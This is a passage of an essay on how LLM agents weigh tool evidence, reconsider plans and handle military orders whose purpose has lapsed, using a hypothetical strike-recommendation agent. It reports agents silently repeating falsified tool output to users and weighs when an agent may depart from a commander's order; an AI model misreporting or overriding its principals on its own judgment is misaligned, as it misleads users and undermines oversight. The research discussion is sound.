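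The agent was right about the biology and, in a sense, about the data, because the researchers had moved the values. With a prior belief that strong, a labelling error could easily be more probable under Bayes' rule than a discovery that overturns textbook knowledge. The study therefore doesn't show that every agent that kept its answer was irrational. But most of those agents never mentioned a conflict, so they hadn't visibly weighed the data against what they knew. Agents also followed reversals that looked biologically ordinary in 67% of runs, only slightly more often than implausible ones. If they had been sensibly discounting implausible data, the difference should have been larger.

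An agent that looks for labelling errors after every surprising result but never after an expected one will find reasons to reject evidence against its plan and miss equally serious faults in evidence that supports it.

### Correct beliefs abandoned for wrong outputs

Agents in other experiments made the opposite mistake and trusted false results. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a web search tool, a second language model that summarised documents, and a tool for running code, then altered the tools' output. When the errors were plausible, agents repeated the false content in their final answers in 68.0% of search runs, 40.1% of summary runs and 35.5% of code runs.

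Relying on a search engine is often sensible, particularly for facts that change, so the results are more telling for questions that the models had answered correctly without a tool. On these, they still adopted the false content in 56.4%, 26.8% and 33.5% of cases. Every model correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after receiving altered search results. Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, adopted false search results about half the time overall, and in 33–40% of cases where they had answered correctly on their own.

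Agents often noticed that something was wrong. Two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in 88–96% of the runs in which they adopted a wrong number from the code tool, and in most of these runs their reasoning included the correct number. Yet across all the models, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated false content from search or code warned the user. Kawada and Kellis similarly found that models correctly rejected invalid solutions to logic problems when checking them separately, but adopted 93–100% of those same solutions when asked to solve the problems.

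Kawada and Kellis also measured how much of a model's earlier belief survives when new evidence arrives. In their model, the final log-odds between a proposed answer $v$ and another answer $y$ are

$$\log \frac{p(v)}{p(y)} = w \log \frac{q(v)}{q(y)} + \phi$$

Here $q$ is the model's probability before the evidence, $p$ is its probability afterwards, and $\phi$ is the effect of the evidence. Bayes' rule requires $w = 1$, which gives the earlier belief full weight. In nine open-weight models doing arithmetic, $w$ was between 0.20 and 0.65, and it was lower for tool outputs than for statements by users. If the bridge agent had $w = 0.4$ and otherwise weighed evidence correctly, a single report would lower its probability from 0.95 to 0.29, even though the report would be a false alarm seven times in ten.

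A false tool report can mislead a model even when the model has an image that contradicts it. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) gave a model pictures containing a known object, along with a false report that a detector had found no such object. The model's probability that the object was visible averaged 0.142, compared with 0.993 when the report was accurate.

The same models seem both too likely to keep their answers and too easily persuaded to change them. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Gemma 3 12B and GPT-4o were more likely to keep an answer when they could see that they had chosen it, but they also gave opposing advice more weight than an ideal Bayesian would.

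The form of the evidence may explain part of the contrast between the experiments. A false search result gives the agent an answer it can copy, while the altered biology data gave it measurements from which it had to infer the answer. If so, the bridge agent might readily accept a false message that the strike has been cancelled and still overlook a true report of the column's position, because only the second requires an inference. None of these experiments tested that comparison directly.

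### What calibrated trust would require

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) explains that in automation research, trust in a system counts as calibrated when the system's actual trustworthiness causes it. For the bridge agent, a source's trustworthiness is determined by the two probabilities in the worked example: how often it reports a crossing when there is one, and how often it reports one when there isn't.

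These probabilities differ between tools, and between claims made with the same tool. A clear drone image of tanks at the ford is strong evidence that they are there, but if trees cover half the crossing, an image without tanks is only weak evidence that they aren't. Agents don't reliably distinguish even between tools. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that search tools made agents severely overconfident, while tools that verify an answer helped calibrate their confidence.

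The agent's own ability matters too. Kawada and Kellis gave models wrong answers that were close to the right one. On problems the models could almost never solve alone, this raised their success rate from 0.4% to 15.6%. On problems they always solved alone, it cut the rate to 40.8%. So no fixed level of trust in a source was best for any of the nine models tested. If a model had to follow one policy for a source that was right 80% of the time, always consulting it was better than never consulting it, but most models still lost some accuracy.

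Zhao, Liu and colleagues, in *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, propose giving a tool no influence when the model already believes the correct answer more strongly than it is expected to after using the tool. Their data fit this idea. In the main model they tested, tool use turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 15.2% of such cases and in 0.5% of the others. But an agent doesn't know which answer is correct. If the bridge agent applied the rule to whatever it was confident about, it could hold its belief at 0.95 against each report in turn, which is the mistake that keeps it at 0.70.

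A general instruction has the same weakness, because it changes how the agent responds to good and bad evidence alike. Suppose "trust tools less" halves the weight of every report on the logarithmic scale. The bridge agent's estimate would then fall to 0.70 only after two independent reports, and to 0.46 after three. If "trust tools more" doubled the weight, the estimate would fall to 0.23 after the first report, even though most first reports are false alarms.

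Yang and colleagues tried several instructions on six models. In each cell below, the first figure is accuracy when the tool was right and the second is how often agents adopted its content when it was wrong:

| Instruction | Web search | Document summaries | Running code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% / 75.4% | 68.1% / 39.0% | 99.8% / 40.2% |
| Compare results with prior knowledge and the task | 90.9% / 67.6% | 63.7% / 29.3% | 100.0% / 31.2% |
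| Verify conflicting results with more tool calls | 94.2% / 70.0% | 69.9% / 35.2% | 99.9% / 30.4% |
| Report conflicts and explain the answer | 93.3% / 72.0% | 66.4% / 38.0% | 99.9% / 38.6% |

Comparing results with prior knowledge made agents more sceptical of false content, but it also reduced their accuracy on search and summaries when the tools were right. Asking for verification avoided this loss, probably because it prompts the agent to gather more evidence instead of changing how much it trusts the evidence it has. Its effect was still modest. The planted answer was fixed for each question, so a second search would tend to return the same falsehood.

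Agents also made poor use of information about reliability. They adopted false search results 71.5% of the time when the researchers labelled the results with a reliability of 0.10, and 73.7% of the time when the label was 0.95. The agents had been told to consider the labels, and a calibrated agent would have adopted the results labelled 0.10 much less often than those labelled 0.95.

Some sceptical instructions have produced better results, but in experiments where all the contradicting evidence was false, so an agent that ignored every contradiction would have scored perfectly. Liu and colleagues told their model to distrust tool outputs that contradicted what it could see. This raised the probability it gave to the visible object from 0.142 to 0.461 and did almost no harm when the tool output was accurate. Zhao, Liu and colleagues gave models misleading clues and found that limiting a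 clue's authority cut the rate of changed answers from 49.8% to 19.1%. If the bridge agent followed Liu and colleagues' instruction, it would distrust the ford report because the report conflicts with footage of a quiet bridge.

*When to Trust Tools?* (2026) takes a more selective approach for maths problems, using a confidence score to decide whether the model should accept each tool result. This lets trust vary between results, but an agent receiving a series of reports would also need to carry its conclusion forward. A useful entry in the bridge agent's notes might be "Column using the bridge: 0.70, down from 0.95, after one report from the northern scouts at 03:40." When another report arrives, the agent can start from 0.70 and check whether it came from the same scouts.

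## Deciding when to reconsider and what to drop

Once the bridge agent has noted a 70% chance that the column will use the bridge, it still has to choose whether to stop drafting and look for the column or finish the draft first. If it never stops to look, it will follow a stale plan to the end, but if it rethinks everything after each drone image, it will never finish a recommendation. It therefore needs a way to decide when to reconsider and, if the plan turns out to be stale, how much of it to drop.

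### Why agents commit to plans

To choose the best possible action at every moment, an agent would have to compare all its options again at every step. That takes time, and the world keeps changing while the agent thinks. In 1987 the philosopher Michael Bratman gave intentions a central role in dealing with this problem. He described an intention as a partial plan that the agent is committed to carrying out. It is more than a combination of beliefs and desires because it also shapes what the agent thinks about next. Rao and Georgeff (1991) build on this account in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, where BDI stands for belief, desire and intention.

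In *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) formalised three roles that Bratman gave to intentions. Once the bridge agent intends to prepare a strike recommendation, it has a problem to work on, such as how to get clear footage. It can rule out options that conflict with the intention, such as sending both drones home. It also has a reason to check whether its actions worked and to try again if they didn't.

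Commitments matter to other people too. If the agent has said it will keep both drones over the bridge, an officer can send scouts to the ford. An agent that might change its mind at any minute would be hard to plan around. But a committed agent will sometimes miss a better option because it isn't looking for one.

### Conditions for giving up a goal

If agents need commitments, they also need conditions for ending them. Cohen and Levesque define intention in terms of a *persistent goal*, which an agent keeps until it comes to believe one of a few specific things. Suppose an agent has a goal $p$ and a reason $q$ for having it. It may drop the goal only once this holds:

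$$\text{BEL}(p) \;\lor\; \text{BEL}(\Box \neg p) \;\lor\; \text{BEL}(\neg q)$$

Here $\text{BEL}$ means "the agent believes that", $\lor$ means "or", $\neg$ means "not" and $\Box$ means "from now on". The agent has to believe that it has achieved the goal, that it never will, or that the reason no longer holds. Commitment is *fanatical* if the agent recognises only the first two conditions and *relativized* if it also recognises the third.

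The third condition matters when an agent works for someone else. Suppose the two sides agree to a ceasefire while the column is still approaching the bridge. The agent hasn't stopped the column and still could, so a fanatically committed agent carries on. An agent with relativized commitment can drop the goal, provided someone recorded the reason for it and news of the ceasefire reaches the agent.

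Rao and Georgeff define three types of agent by how long each keeps an intention. The last two columns show what each type would do about the strike on the bridge after believing the news:

| Type of agent | Keeps an intention until | Column is across the river | Ceasefire removes the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes it has succeeded | Continues | Continues |
| Single-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes it can | May stop | Continues |
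| Open-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal | May stop | May stop |

The open-minded agent may stop in both cases because, in this theory, an agent can have only goals it believes are achievable.

Rao and Georgeff prove that a blind agent must eventually believe it has achieved what it intends. They assume that no agent keeps an intention forever, and a blind agent can give one up only by believing that it has succeeded. If all its beliefs are true, it will succeed, but Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that real agents often can't avoid false beliefs. An agent with false beliefs may be able to finish only by believing in a success that never happened. A language-model agent is in a similar position if its harness accepts no ending except "task complete".

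Rao and Georgeff also describe an agent that is open-minded about its ends and single-minded about its means. It can change its goals, but once it has chosen a way to reach one, it doesn't look for a better way. An agent under orders should arguably be free to change its methods but not to choose new goals for itself.

All these conditions depend on what the agent believes. A single-minded agent that reads the ford report but keeps its old belief about the column will go on drafting and still meet the definition of single-mindedness. The definitions also don't specify how often an agent should check whether it still has reason to continue.

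### Bold and cautious agents

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), David Kinny and Michael Georgeff compared agents that reconsider their plans at different rates. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated robot in an unpredictable environment that Pollack and Ringuette designed for comparing reasoning strategies (*Introducing the Tileworld*, 1990). In the simplified version, holes appear and disappear on a grid, and the agent scores by reaching a hole before it vanishes. A *bold* agent finishes its current plan before reconsidering, while a *cautious* agent reconsiders after every step.

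Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent much of their time re-examining plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents did better because they noticed when their target had disappeared and could pick another. How often an agent should reconsider therefore depends on how fast its assumptions go out of date.

*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* reports a related trade-off in language models. Some agents planned all the way to the goal by assuming facts they hadn't observed. Others planned only as far as their observations allowed, then looked again. Both had similar success rates in the coin-finding game. When the researchers supplied statistics about where rooms usually were, the agents that planned all the way needed about 40% fewer model calls. Without the statistics, those agents saved few calls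 and had many more failed attempts.

The statistics were always accurate, so the experiment doesn't measure how much worse an agent does when it plans with outdated information. Its failures also did little harm, because an agent that tried to walk through a missing door could plan again. A count of failed attempts would give that mistake the same weight as a strike on the wrong bridge.

### When a check is worth its cost

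A simple rule takes those differences into account. An agent should check its plan when

$$p \times d \times L > c + f$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the plan is stale, $d$ is the chance that the check reveals it, and $L$ is the loss the agent would then avoid. The loss from checking is $c$, and $f$ is the expected loss from a *false stop*, in which the check makes the agent abandon a good plan.

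Suppose the bridge agent is about to send its recommendation to the artillery. The plan has a 5% chance of being stale, a check would reveal this 80% of the time, and the avoidable loss is 200 in some common unit. Checking costs 3. A check wrongly stops a good plan 10% of the time, at a cost of 20, so the expected cost of a false stop is 0.95 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.9. The comparison is

$$0.05 \times 0.8 \times 200 = 8 \quad > \quad 3 + 1.9 = 4.9$$

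so the agent should check. If it is only about to reword a paragraph, a mistake might cost 20 instead of 200:

$$0.05 \times 0.8 \times 20 = 0.8 \quad < \quad 4.9$$

It should then carry on, although the plan is just as likely to be stale.

The chance of staleness rises with the time since the last check. If a plan has a chance $h$ of going stale at each step, the chance that it has done so after $n$ steps is $1-(1-h)^n$. With the other figures unchanged, and $f$ recalculated as the plan becomes less likely to be good, a check first becomes worthwhile after this many steps:

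| Chance of going stale at each step | Avoidable loss of 200 | Avoidable loss of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 steps | 33 steps |
| 5% | 1 step | 7 steps |

This agrees with the Tileworld results, since an agent needs to check more often when the world changes faster. But how often it should check also depends on the size of the loss, so a fixed interval will be too long before some steps and too short before others.

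Irreversible steps deserve more checks because nothing the agent learns afterwards can reduce the loss. If the agent skips a check before rewording a paragraph, a later check can still catch the problem with only a few minutes' work lost. A strike can't be undone, so the last check before it should come as late as possible while leaving time to act on the result. If the strike is at 05:50, a check at 05:00 gives little protection against a change at 05:40.

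Stopping can also be irreversible. If the column is approaching the bridge, a false stop at 05:55 could let it cross. If the loss from a false stop is 200 instead of 20, its expected loss rises from 1.9 to 19 and the total rises to 22, well above the benefit of 8. The agent would then need a check that doesn't interrupt the work, such as sending one drone to the ford and leaving the other over the bridge.

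The avoidable loss also depends on what the agent would have done without the check. If the bridge agent would have caught half of its stale plans in time anyway, the loss avoided falls from 200 to 100 and the benefit from 8 to 4, so the check is no longer worthwhile. How often agents recover unaided depends on the task. In the runs Duan and colleagues studied, they recovered from 54.8% of errors in desktop tasks but only 32.8% in web tasks.

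Duan and colleagues also trained a system to predict, when an error occurred, whether the agent would recover. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it identified 64% of the errors that the agent failed to fix, and 72% of its warnings were correct. These figures could help to estimate $d$ and $f$, but they cover errors in general, and the researchers didn't test the effect of acting on a warning. For stale plans, most of the numbers in the rule will be guesses. The rule is still useful for comparing steps, because an agent can usually tell that more is at stake in a strike than in a paragraph.

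### Four tests of changing circumstances

The rule assumes that an agent can make a better plan once it knows about a change. Recent benchmarks test this assumption with several kinds of change. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark in which a tool breaks during the task. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) has agents make household plans and reveals a hidden constraint only after a plan breaks it. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) uses a simulated client who cancels and rearranges the steps of a purchasing project. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) changes the conditions of a grid game during play.

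| Test | What the agent learns directly | What it has to work out | Best score | Other scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolMaze (Zhu and colleagues) | An error message for half of the fault types, and in some runs a general warning | Whether a normal-looking result is wrong, and how to get round the fault | 46% | 22–31% for four leading models without the warning |
| AdaPlanBench (Liu, Qian and colleagues) | Which constraints its plan broke | A workable plan that breaks none | 68% | 35% for the median of ten models |
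| Purchasing project (Zhang and colleagues) | The client's changes, in a message | Which later requests the changes affect | 98% with enforced rules | 38% with only the transcript |
| Grid game (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka) | The results of its actions, and a log entry when the environment shifts | What has changed and how to respond | 50% | 34–48% for three other leading models |

Each test defines success differently, so the scores don't show which kind of change is hardest. The grid scores are for the smallest grid, and the purchasing scores are for one model under different conditions. The tests also differ in how much help they give the agent. AdaPlanBench identifies the broken constraint for the agent, so failing to notice the change can't explain a low score there.

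### A tool breaks

In ToolMaze, the agent attempts each of 400 tasks once with working tools and once with each of four faults. The broken tool returns either an error message or a plausible but wrong output, and the fault is either temporary, so a retry works, or permanent. If the fault is permanent, the agent must use another tool or, if there is none, decide to stop.

These are the average recovery rates across nine models that had received a warning about unreliable tools:

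| | Temporary fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 81% | 38% |
| Wrong output in the correct format | 28% | 18% |

The drop from the first row to the second fits the earlier finding that agents react much better to explicit errors. The drop from 81% to 38% shows a separate problem, because agents had an error message in both cases. A permanent fault also required them to find another way to do the task or recognise that there wasn't one, and they usually failed.

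The warning told agents that tools might fail and outlined ways to recover. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's average success rate under faults from 22% to 42%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate when tools temporarily returned wrong outputs rose from 7% to 43%, so the model could handle many of these faults when warned. But Zhu and colleagues used the warning only in runs with a fault, so their results don't show how often a warned agent would distrust a working tool, which is the false-stop term in the rule.

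Larger models alone may not solve the problem. Among six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with an 18-point gain in success when tools worked, but only a 5-point gain in recovery from faults. This comparison can't isolate the effect of size, though, because the models come from several developers and also differ in training.

### A hidden constraint appears

In one AdaPlanBench task, the agent has to remove wrinkles from a suit. If it proposes an iron, it may learn that there isn't one in the house, or that the user is worried about tools that get very hot. The standard version averages about 20 constraints on available tools and 22 on user preferences. The agent keeps proposing plans until one meets every constraint, it runs out of turns, or it fails twice in a row to uncover anything new.

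GPT-5 scored highest, at 67.75%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 34.53%, although 91% of its tasks ended with a plan that broke no constraints. Most of its plans failed because the language-model judges rated them unworkable, for example because a tool couldn't have the intended effect. The model had adapted to each new restriction but neglected the original goal. The bridge agent would make the same mistake if it recommended striking an empty field to avoid every forbidden target.

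Forgetting the constraints explains only a small part of this. When Liu, Qian and colleagues listed every known constraint at each turn, the share of tasks ending with a permitted plan typically rose by 5–15 points. The share ending with a plan that was also workable rose by less than 3 points for three of the four models tested. Nobody carried out the plans, so these results depend on the judges' opinions, which closely matched human ratings.

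The grid game is harder because the agent has to infer much of what has changed. It has to collect keys and leave through a door, but it sees only the nearby squares, and some of those appear incorrectly. Conditions such as how reliably it moves can change every 25 steps, and every 50 steps the game may move it somewhere else. After 100 steps, the agent's own abilities change. For instance, it can become more likely to slip.

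The best success rate fell from 50% on the smallest grid to 38% on the largest. However, most successful runs probably finished before the change at step 100, since those of the four leading models averaged 23–43 steps on the smallest grid and 42–85 on the largest. The main experiment also combined every difficulty, which makes it hard to tell whether an agent failed because it didn't adapt or because it misread the grid.

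### The user changes or cancels the request

In the purchasing project, the client gives the agent a list of steps, such as requesting quotes and choosing a supplier, then asks for them one at a time and often out of order. Partway through, the client cancels one step and changes what other steps depend on. The agent must carry out each permitted step once, refuse cancelled or blocked steps, and repeat finished work only if the client says to.

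Zhang and colleagues varied how the agent received the current state of the project. These are the shares of 15-step projects that Qwen3-235B completed without a mistake when it didn't reason before each reply:

| What the agent received | Flawless projects |
|---|---|
| The conversation so far | 38% |
| The conversation and an accurate checklist at every turn | 55% |
| The conversation and a direct instruction at every turn, such as "already done" | 84% |
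| The same instruction, with a program that blocked forbidden actions | 98% |

The checklist was always correct, but the agent didn't reliably act on it. In one project, the client again mentioned an insurance certificate that the agent had already obtained. The agent wrote that the checklist showed this step as done, then ordered another one. An instruction worked better because the agent no longer had to work out what the checklist implied for the current request.

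The 98% is weak evidence about the agent itself, because Zhang and colleagues calculate that a memoryless policy that tried to carry out every request would score 99% behind the same block. The block also can't supply a missing action. It could stop the bridge agent from sending a cancelled strike recommendation, but it couldn't make the agent look for the column at the ford.

Blocking works best when a program can determine what is permitted. On a benchmark for airline customer service, a block based on the airline's rules raised a model's success rate from 39% to 54%. On PM-Bench, where the agent has to recognise from ordinary text when an action is due, enforcing the program's judgement made a smaller model do worse than it did with only the transcript. In the purchasing project, blocking no longer had a clear advantage over instructions when the model reasoned before each reply.

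### Changing the next step or dropping the assumption

Blocking an action, retrying it or switching tools is enough if only the agent's next action is outdated. If the plan itself is outdated, the agent must also drop the assumption that is no longer true and everything that depends on it. Otherwise, a new plan can rely on the same false assumption that made the old one fail, as the 95 failed runs showed.

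Fixing only some errors may bring little benefit. In the runs that Duan and colleagues studied, agents completed 60% of tasks when they recovered from all their errors, 18% when they recovered from some and 21% when they recovered from none. A run with partial recovery must contain at least two errors, so these tasks may have been harder. Still, the figures suggest that the number of errors an agent fixes is a poor measure of whether its plan is likely to succeed.

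The rule for checks must also account for how often the agent's new plan fixes the actual problem. In the earlier example, suppose the agent stops whenever the check finds a problem, but half of its new plans repeat the same false assumption. The expected benefit falls from 8 to 4, below the 4.9 needed to justify the check. If fewer new plans repeated the assumption, the same check could be worthwhile again.

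One remedy is to list a plan's assumptions in the plan itself. Researchers often write plans in PDDL, a formal language that specifies what must be true before each action and what the action will change. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) compared PDDL plans with plans in ordinary language on 104 web tasks. The PDDL plans averaged 4.4 main steps instead of 5.5, and agents carried them out more successfully. The experiment didn't test stale assumptions, so it is stronger evidence for formal plans than for listing assumptions.

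Writing an assumption down can also make it look more certain. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, some agents wrote their assumptions into PDDL files, where a statistic such as "83% of the time, room 3 is west of room 8" could become a plain statement that room 3 was west of room 8. A more useful entry for the bridge agent would be "The column will use the bridge (95% likely). A sighting north of the river would count against this." This would give the agent something specific to check and a reason to connect the ford report to the plan.

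Scheduled checks make an agent more likely to examine whether its plan is working. Aghzal and colleagues had a language model judge whether each main step had achieved its purpose. After repeated failures, the agent could revise the rest of the plan or write a new one. A single round of replanning substantially increased success, although the revised plans were less similar to human plans. They suggest that exploring a website helped the agents write plans that fitted it. The extra attempts may also have helped.

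The usefulness of a scheduled check depends heavily on what question the agent has to answer. "Did the last step work?" would catch a web page that failed to load, but the bridge agent could truthfully answer yes after every step. The agent would test its assumption by answering "Is the column still going to use the bridge?", which it can't do from footage of the bridge alone. The estimate-verify-update method should help if the agent's expectations include the column's route.

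Another option is to give the plan to a separate reviewer, who might notice what the agent has missed. Liu, Qian and colleagues tested feedback on plans that met every constraint but fell short in other ways, such as being unlikely to work. After several rounds of revision, accuracy rose by about 10 points, but the share of tasks with a plan that met every constraint fell by roughly 20 points for the two proprietary models and 40 for the two open ones. The models seem to have fixed the fault they were given feedback on and broken something that had been right. A reviewer therefore needs to check the whole revised plan, including the parts that passed before.

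Revision rules deal most directly with what to drop. In *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision*, an agent keeps, patches or discards each finished piece of work when the user changes a request. For example, suppose an agent searching for hotels has filtered the results by location and then by rating. If the user also asks for reviews, the agent can keep both filters. If the user now wants to be near the airport, the agent has to discard the location filter and everything after it.

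A model that checks each piece separately can easily get the second case wrong. The rating filter looks valid because the user's rating requirement hasn't changed, but the filter was applied to hotels in the old location. The paper proves that no fixed rule can always avoid both stale results and unnecessary work if it sees only a piece's own requirement and whether that requirement changed. With the same inputs, the right choice may be to keep the piece or to discard it, depending on what happened earlier in the plan.

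The proposed solution splits the job. A language model answers a single question about what kind of change the user has made, and an ordinary program follows the recorded dependencies to find everything it affects. The paper tested GPT-4o on 188 artificial plans:

| How the model judged finished work | Possible savings achieved | Stale results reused |
|---|---|---|
| Each piece separately | 28% | 30 |
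| Each piece, with the status of the work it used | 52% | 2 |
| One question about the change, then a program | 100% | 0 |

On a set of travel tasks, the full method saved 43% compared with restarting from scratch and always gave a correct result. When users described their changes less explicitly, it achieved 90% of the possible savings and still didn't reuse stale results.

Replacing an agent's message history after a change can also help. In 120 runs with GPT-5, agents that kept their finished work and full message history succeeded in 11% of tasks, the same as agents that restarted. Agents that kept their work but had the history replaced with a statement of what was done and what remained succeeded in 52%. Old messages can apparently hold an agent back even when a program has correctly sorted its work, which fits the evidence on attachment to early context.

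These results depend on complete records. A program can't discard work based on an assumption nobody wrote down, and many of the most dangerous assumptions are unwritten. If a dependency is unclear, the cautious choice is to treat the work as affected, even if that means redoing some of it.

For the bridge agent, the assumption to trace is that the column will use the bridge. If the agent has confirmed that the column crossed at the ford, its commitments would sort like this:

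| Commitment or finished work | What should happen to it |
|---|---|
| Avoid striking civilians | Keep, because it doesn't depend on the column's route |
| Description of the column's vehicles | Keep, but note when the agent last confirmed it |
| Hold the drones over the bridge | Discard, and use them to find the column |
| Recommendation to strike the bridge | Discard, including the versions with other weapons |
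| Draft already with the artillery | Withdraw, because deleting the agent's copy changes nothing there |
| Stop the column from crossing before 06:00 | Report to the officer as no longer possible |

Dropping the assumption changes four rows of this table at once, while an agent that changed only its next step would leave most of the table unchanged. The officer also has to decide whether to pursue the column on the other side of the river, which is a new question.

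## When the purpose of a military order has lapsed

An agent that finds its plan outdated can discard its own drafts and move its own drones, but it is not as free to change the goal, because an officer set it. To judge whether it should still pursue that goal, the agent has to know the purpose of the order.

### Task, purpose and intent

A *tasking* is a military order that assigns a task, normally with the reason for it. Under the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), commanders tell each subordinate unit who does what, when, where and why, with particular emphasis on why. The Canadian Army's *Command* (2018) has commanders express each task as both an activity and an effect. For the bridge agent, the activity is keeping two drones over the bridge and preparing a strike recommendation. The effect is that the armoured column doesn't cross before 06:00.

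The *commander's intent* explains why that effect matters. It briefly states the operation's purpose and the situation the commander wants at the end. Suppose the commander at the bridge writes: "Keep enemy armour out of the northern town until the hospital there is empty. At the end, every patient has left and we still hold the town." Stopping the column at the bridge is one way to achieve this.

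The agent's order therefore has a narrow purpose, stopping the crossing, and a broader one, protecting the evacuation. Once the column has crossed at the ford, the narrow purpose can no longer be achieved, but the broader one may still be, because the column has yet to drive to the town. An agent that knows only the narrow purpose can report the failure, but one that also knows the broader purpose can point out that the road from the ford is now the place to watch. This is partly why both armies want subordinates to understand the intent of commanders two levels above them.

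Commanders state their intent so that subordinates can keep working towards it when the plan fails and no new orders arrive. This approach, called *mission command*, goes back to Prussian reformers who had seen Napoleon defeat their army at Jena. They concluded that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. The British Army has also adopted mission command, and its Centre for Army Leadership (2024) describes leaders who give followers freedom of action "with a reason why and within a clear intent".

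### What a subordinate may do

The U.S. Army expects subordinates to follow their orders until they realise the orders no longer suit the situation. They must then adjust on their own initiative, within the commander's intent, and report when they can. Before departing from an order, they consider whether the change would further the intent and whether its benefits outweigh the risk of disrupting the rest of the operation.

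Whether subordinates consult the commander or act on their own depends mainly on urgency. If there is time, they try to tell the commander what has changed and what they recommend. If they can't reach the commander, or an opportunity is about to pass, they must act without permission. When they are unsure whether to ask or act, they should act, provided they can do so within the commander's intent.

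These rules are meant to keep subordinates from waiting while a battle changes. The U.S. Army's examples of reasons to depart from an order are an unforeseen enemy move, a new or more serious threat, and an opportunity better than the original plan. In each case the subordinate still pursues the commander's purpose but needs another way to achieve it. The rules give less guidance when that purpose has lapsed, because the subordinate then has no goal to pursue on their own initiative.

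### Four ways a purpose can lapse

A tasking has a *lapsed purpose* when the agent can still carry it out, but doing so no longer serves the end for which the commander gave it. This can happen in at least four ways:

| How the purpose lapses | News that reaches the bridge agent | Where the agent could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Others have achieved it | Another unit has destroyed the column | Drone footage of the wrecks |
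| It has become unattainable | The column is already across the river | Drone footage of the northern bank |
| A new decision has superseded it | The commander now wants the column to cross, to trap it on the far side | The commander's headquarters |
| It has lost its legal or political basis | The two sides have agreed a ceasefire | The commander's headquarters |

Once the agent believes the news, all four meet Cohen and Levesque's conditions for dropping a goal.

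An agent can learn from drone footage that a column has been destroyed or has already crossed the river. To learn of a ceasefire or a commander's change of mind, it needs a message, and it has to establish that the message is genuine. A genuine message requires less inference, however. "Ceasefire in force, cancel all strikes" is an instruction, while "column sighted north of the river" is a fact from which the agent has to infer that its order no longer serves its purpose.

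Purposes can also lapse partly or temporarily. If only half of the column has crossed the bridge, a strike on it could still stop the other half. A ceasefire due at 06:00 does not remove the basis for a strike at 05:00, although the commander may no longer want one. Once a ceasefire begins, the strike recommendation loses its purpose, but the officer may still want the drones to stay and check that the column keeps to the agreement. Ceasefires can also collapse, so the agent would do better to mark its drafts clearly as suspended than to delete them.

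### Why nothing looks wrong

An outdated plan is hardest to notice when the purpose of the order has lapsed, because every tool call still succeeds. For example, an agent may be following an order meant to "stop the column crossing before 06:00" when it receives a report that "the column crossed at the ford." The instruction is clear and the report is true. The agent will notice the contradiction only if it compares the report with the reason for the order, and none of its tools does that.

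The agent also needs the reason for the order in its context. If an officer copies only the activity into the agent's instructions ("keep two drones over the bridge and prepare a strike recommendation"), the ford report no longer contradicts anything the agent has been told about the order's purpose. A summary that shortens the order could have the same effect. The agent might still guess the purpose, but if it didn't, the fault would lie largely with whoever left the purpose out.

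Military planners have routines for checking whether orders still fit the situation, without waiting for an error. In *The Three Step Estimate*, a method for planning operations, a commander finishes analysing the mission by asking whether anything has changed since the superior issued the orders. In *Tips for CMAP Post H Planning*, an Australian Army planning aid published by The Cove, a patrol leader asks after an incident what the commander wants and why, and whether the incident affects the task. An agent could answer the same questions. For the bridge agent, answering them on a fixed schedule would be safer than waiting for an incident, because the ford report arrives as one routine message among many.

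### The argument for stopping

Suppose the agent does put the report and the order together. The argument that it should stop then goes like this:

1. The commander gave the order for a purpose.
2. The evidence shows that the purpose has gone.
3. The commander's intent outranks the literal task.
4. So the agent should stop carrying out the task.

The conclusion follows only if the first premise is strengthened to say that the lapsed purpose was the order's only one. The order may serve a second purpose that nobody told the agent about. Perhaps the commander put the drones over the bridge for the enemy to see, hoping to push the column towards the ford, where anti-tank teams are waiting. The report about the ford would then mean that the plan is working, and an agent that moved its drones might give the trap away.

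A commander may have good reasons to hide a feint from an agent whose messages many people can read. The agent can't rule this out by rereading its order, because the order wouldn't mention a secret feint. But most orders are not feints, and an agent that assumed a hidden purpose whenever the stated one lapsed would never stop following outdated orders. The agent therefore has reason to ask the officer before changing anything the enemy can see, but it should still give the officer the ford report.

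The second premise depends on how good the evidence is. The enemy may have faked the crossing, and repeated reports can't rule that out if one deception fools every source. An enemy can also make it look as if an order's purpose has been achieved. The U.S. Army recounts how American soldiers in the Argonne Forest in 1918 attacked Germans who seemed to be retreating before superior numbers. The Germans were falling back to prepared positions, and they opened fire once the Americans had followed them in. An agent that reads "enemy withdrawing" as "purpose achieved" could make the same mistake.

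Routine stopping would also be easy for an enemy to exploit. If the agent halts whenever a report suggests that the purpose of its order has lapsed, anyone who can plant such a report can halt it. This is a serious objection to an automatic rule, but a weaker one to pausing long enough to check the report.

Doctrine supports the third premise fairly well, at least for soldiers. The U.S. Army wants subordinates to meet the commander's intent instead of sticking to a plan that has stopped working. The Canadian Army goes further and has planners consider the desired end state first, so that forces take only actions likely to lead to it. A strike on an empty bridge fails that test. The rule concerns planning, but it would be odd to drop it once the operation had begun.

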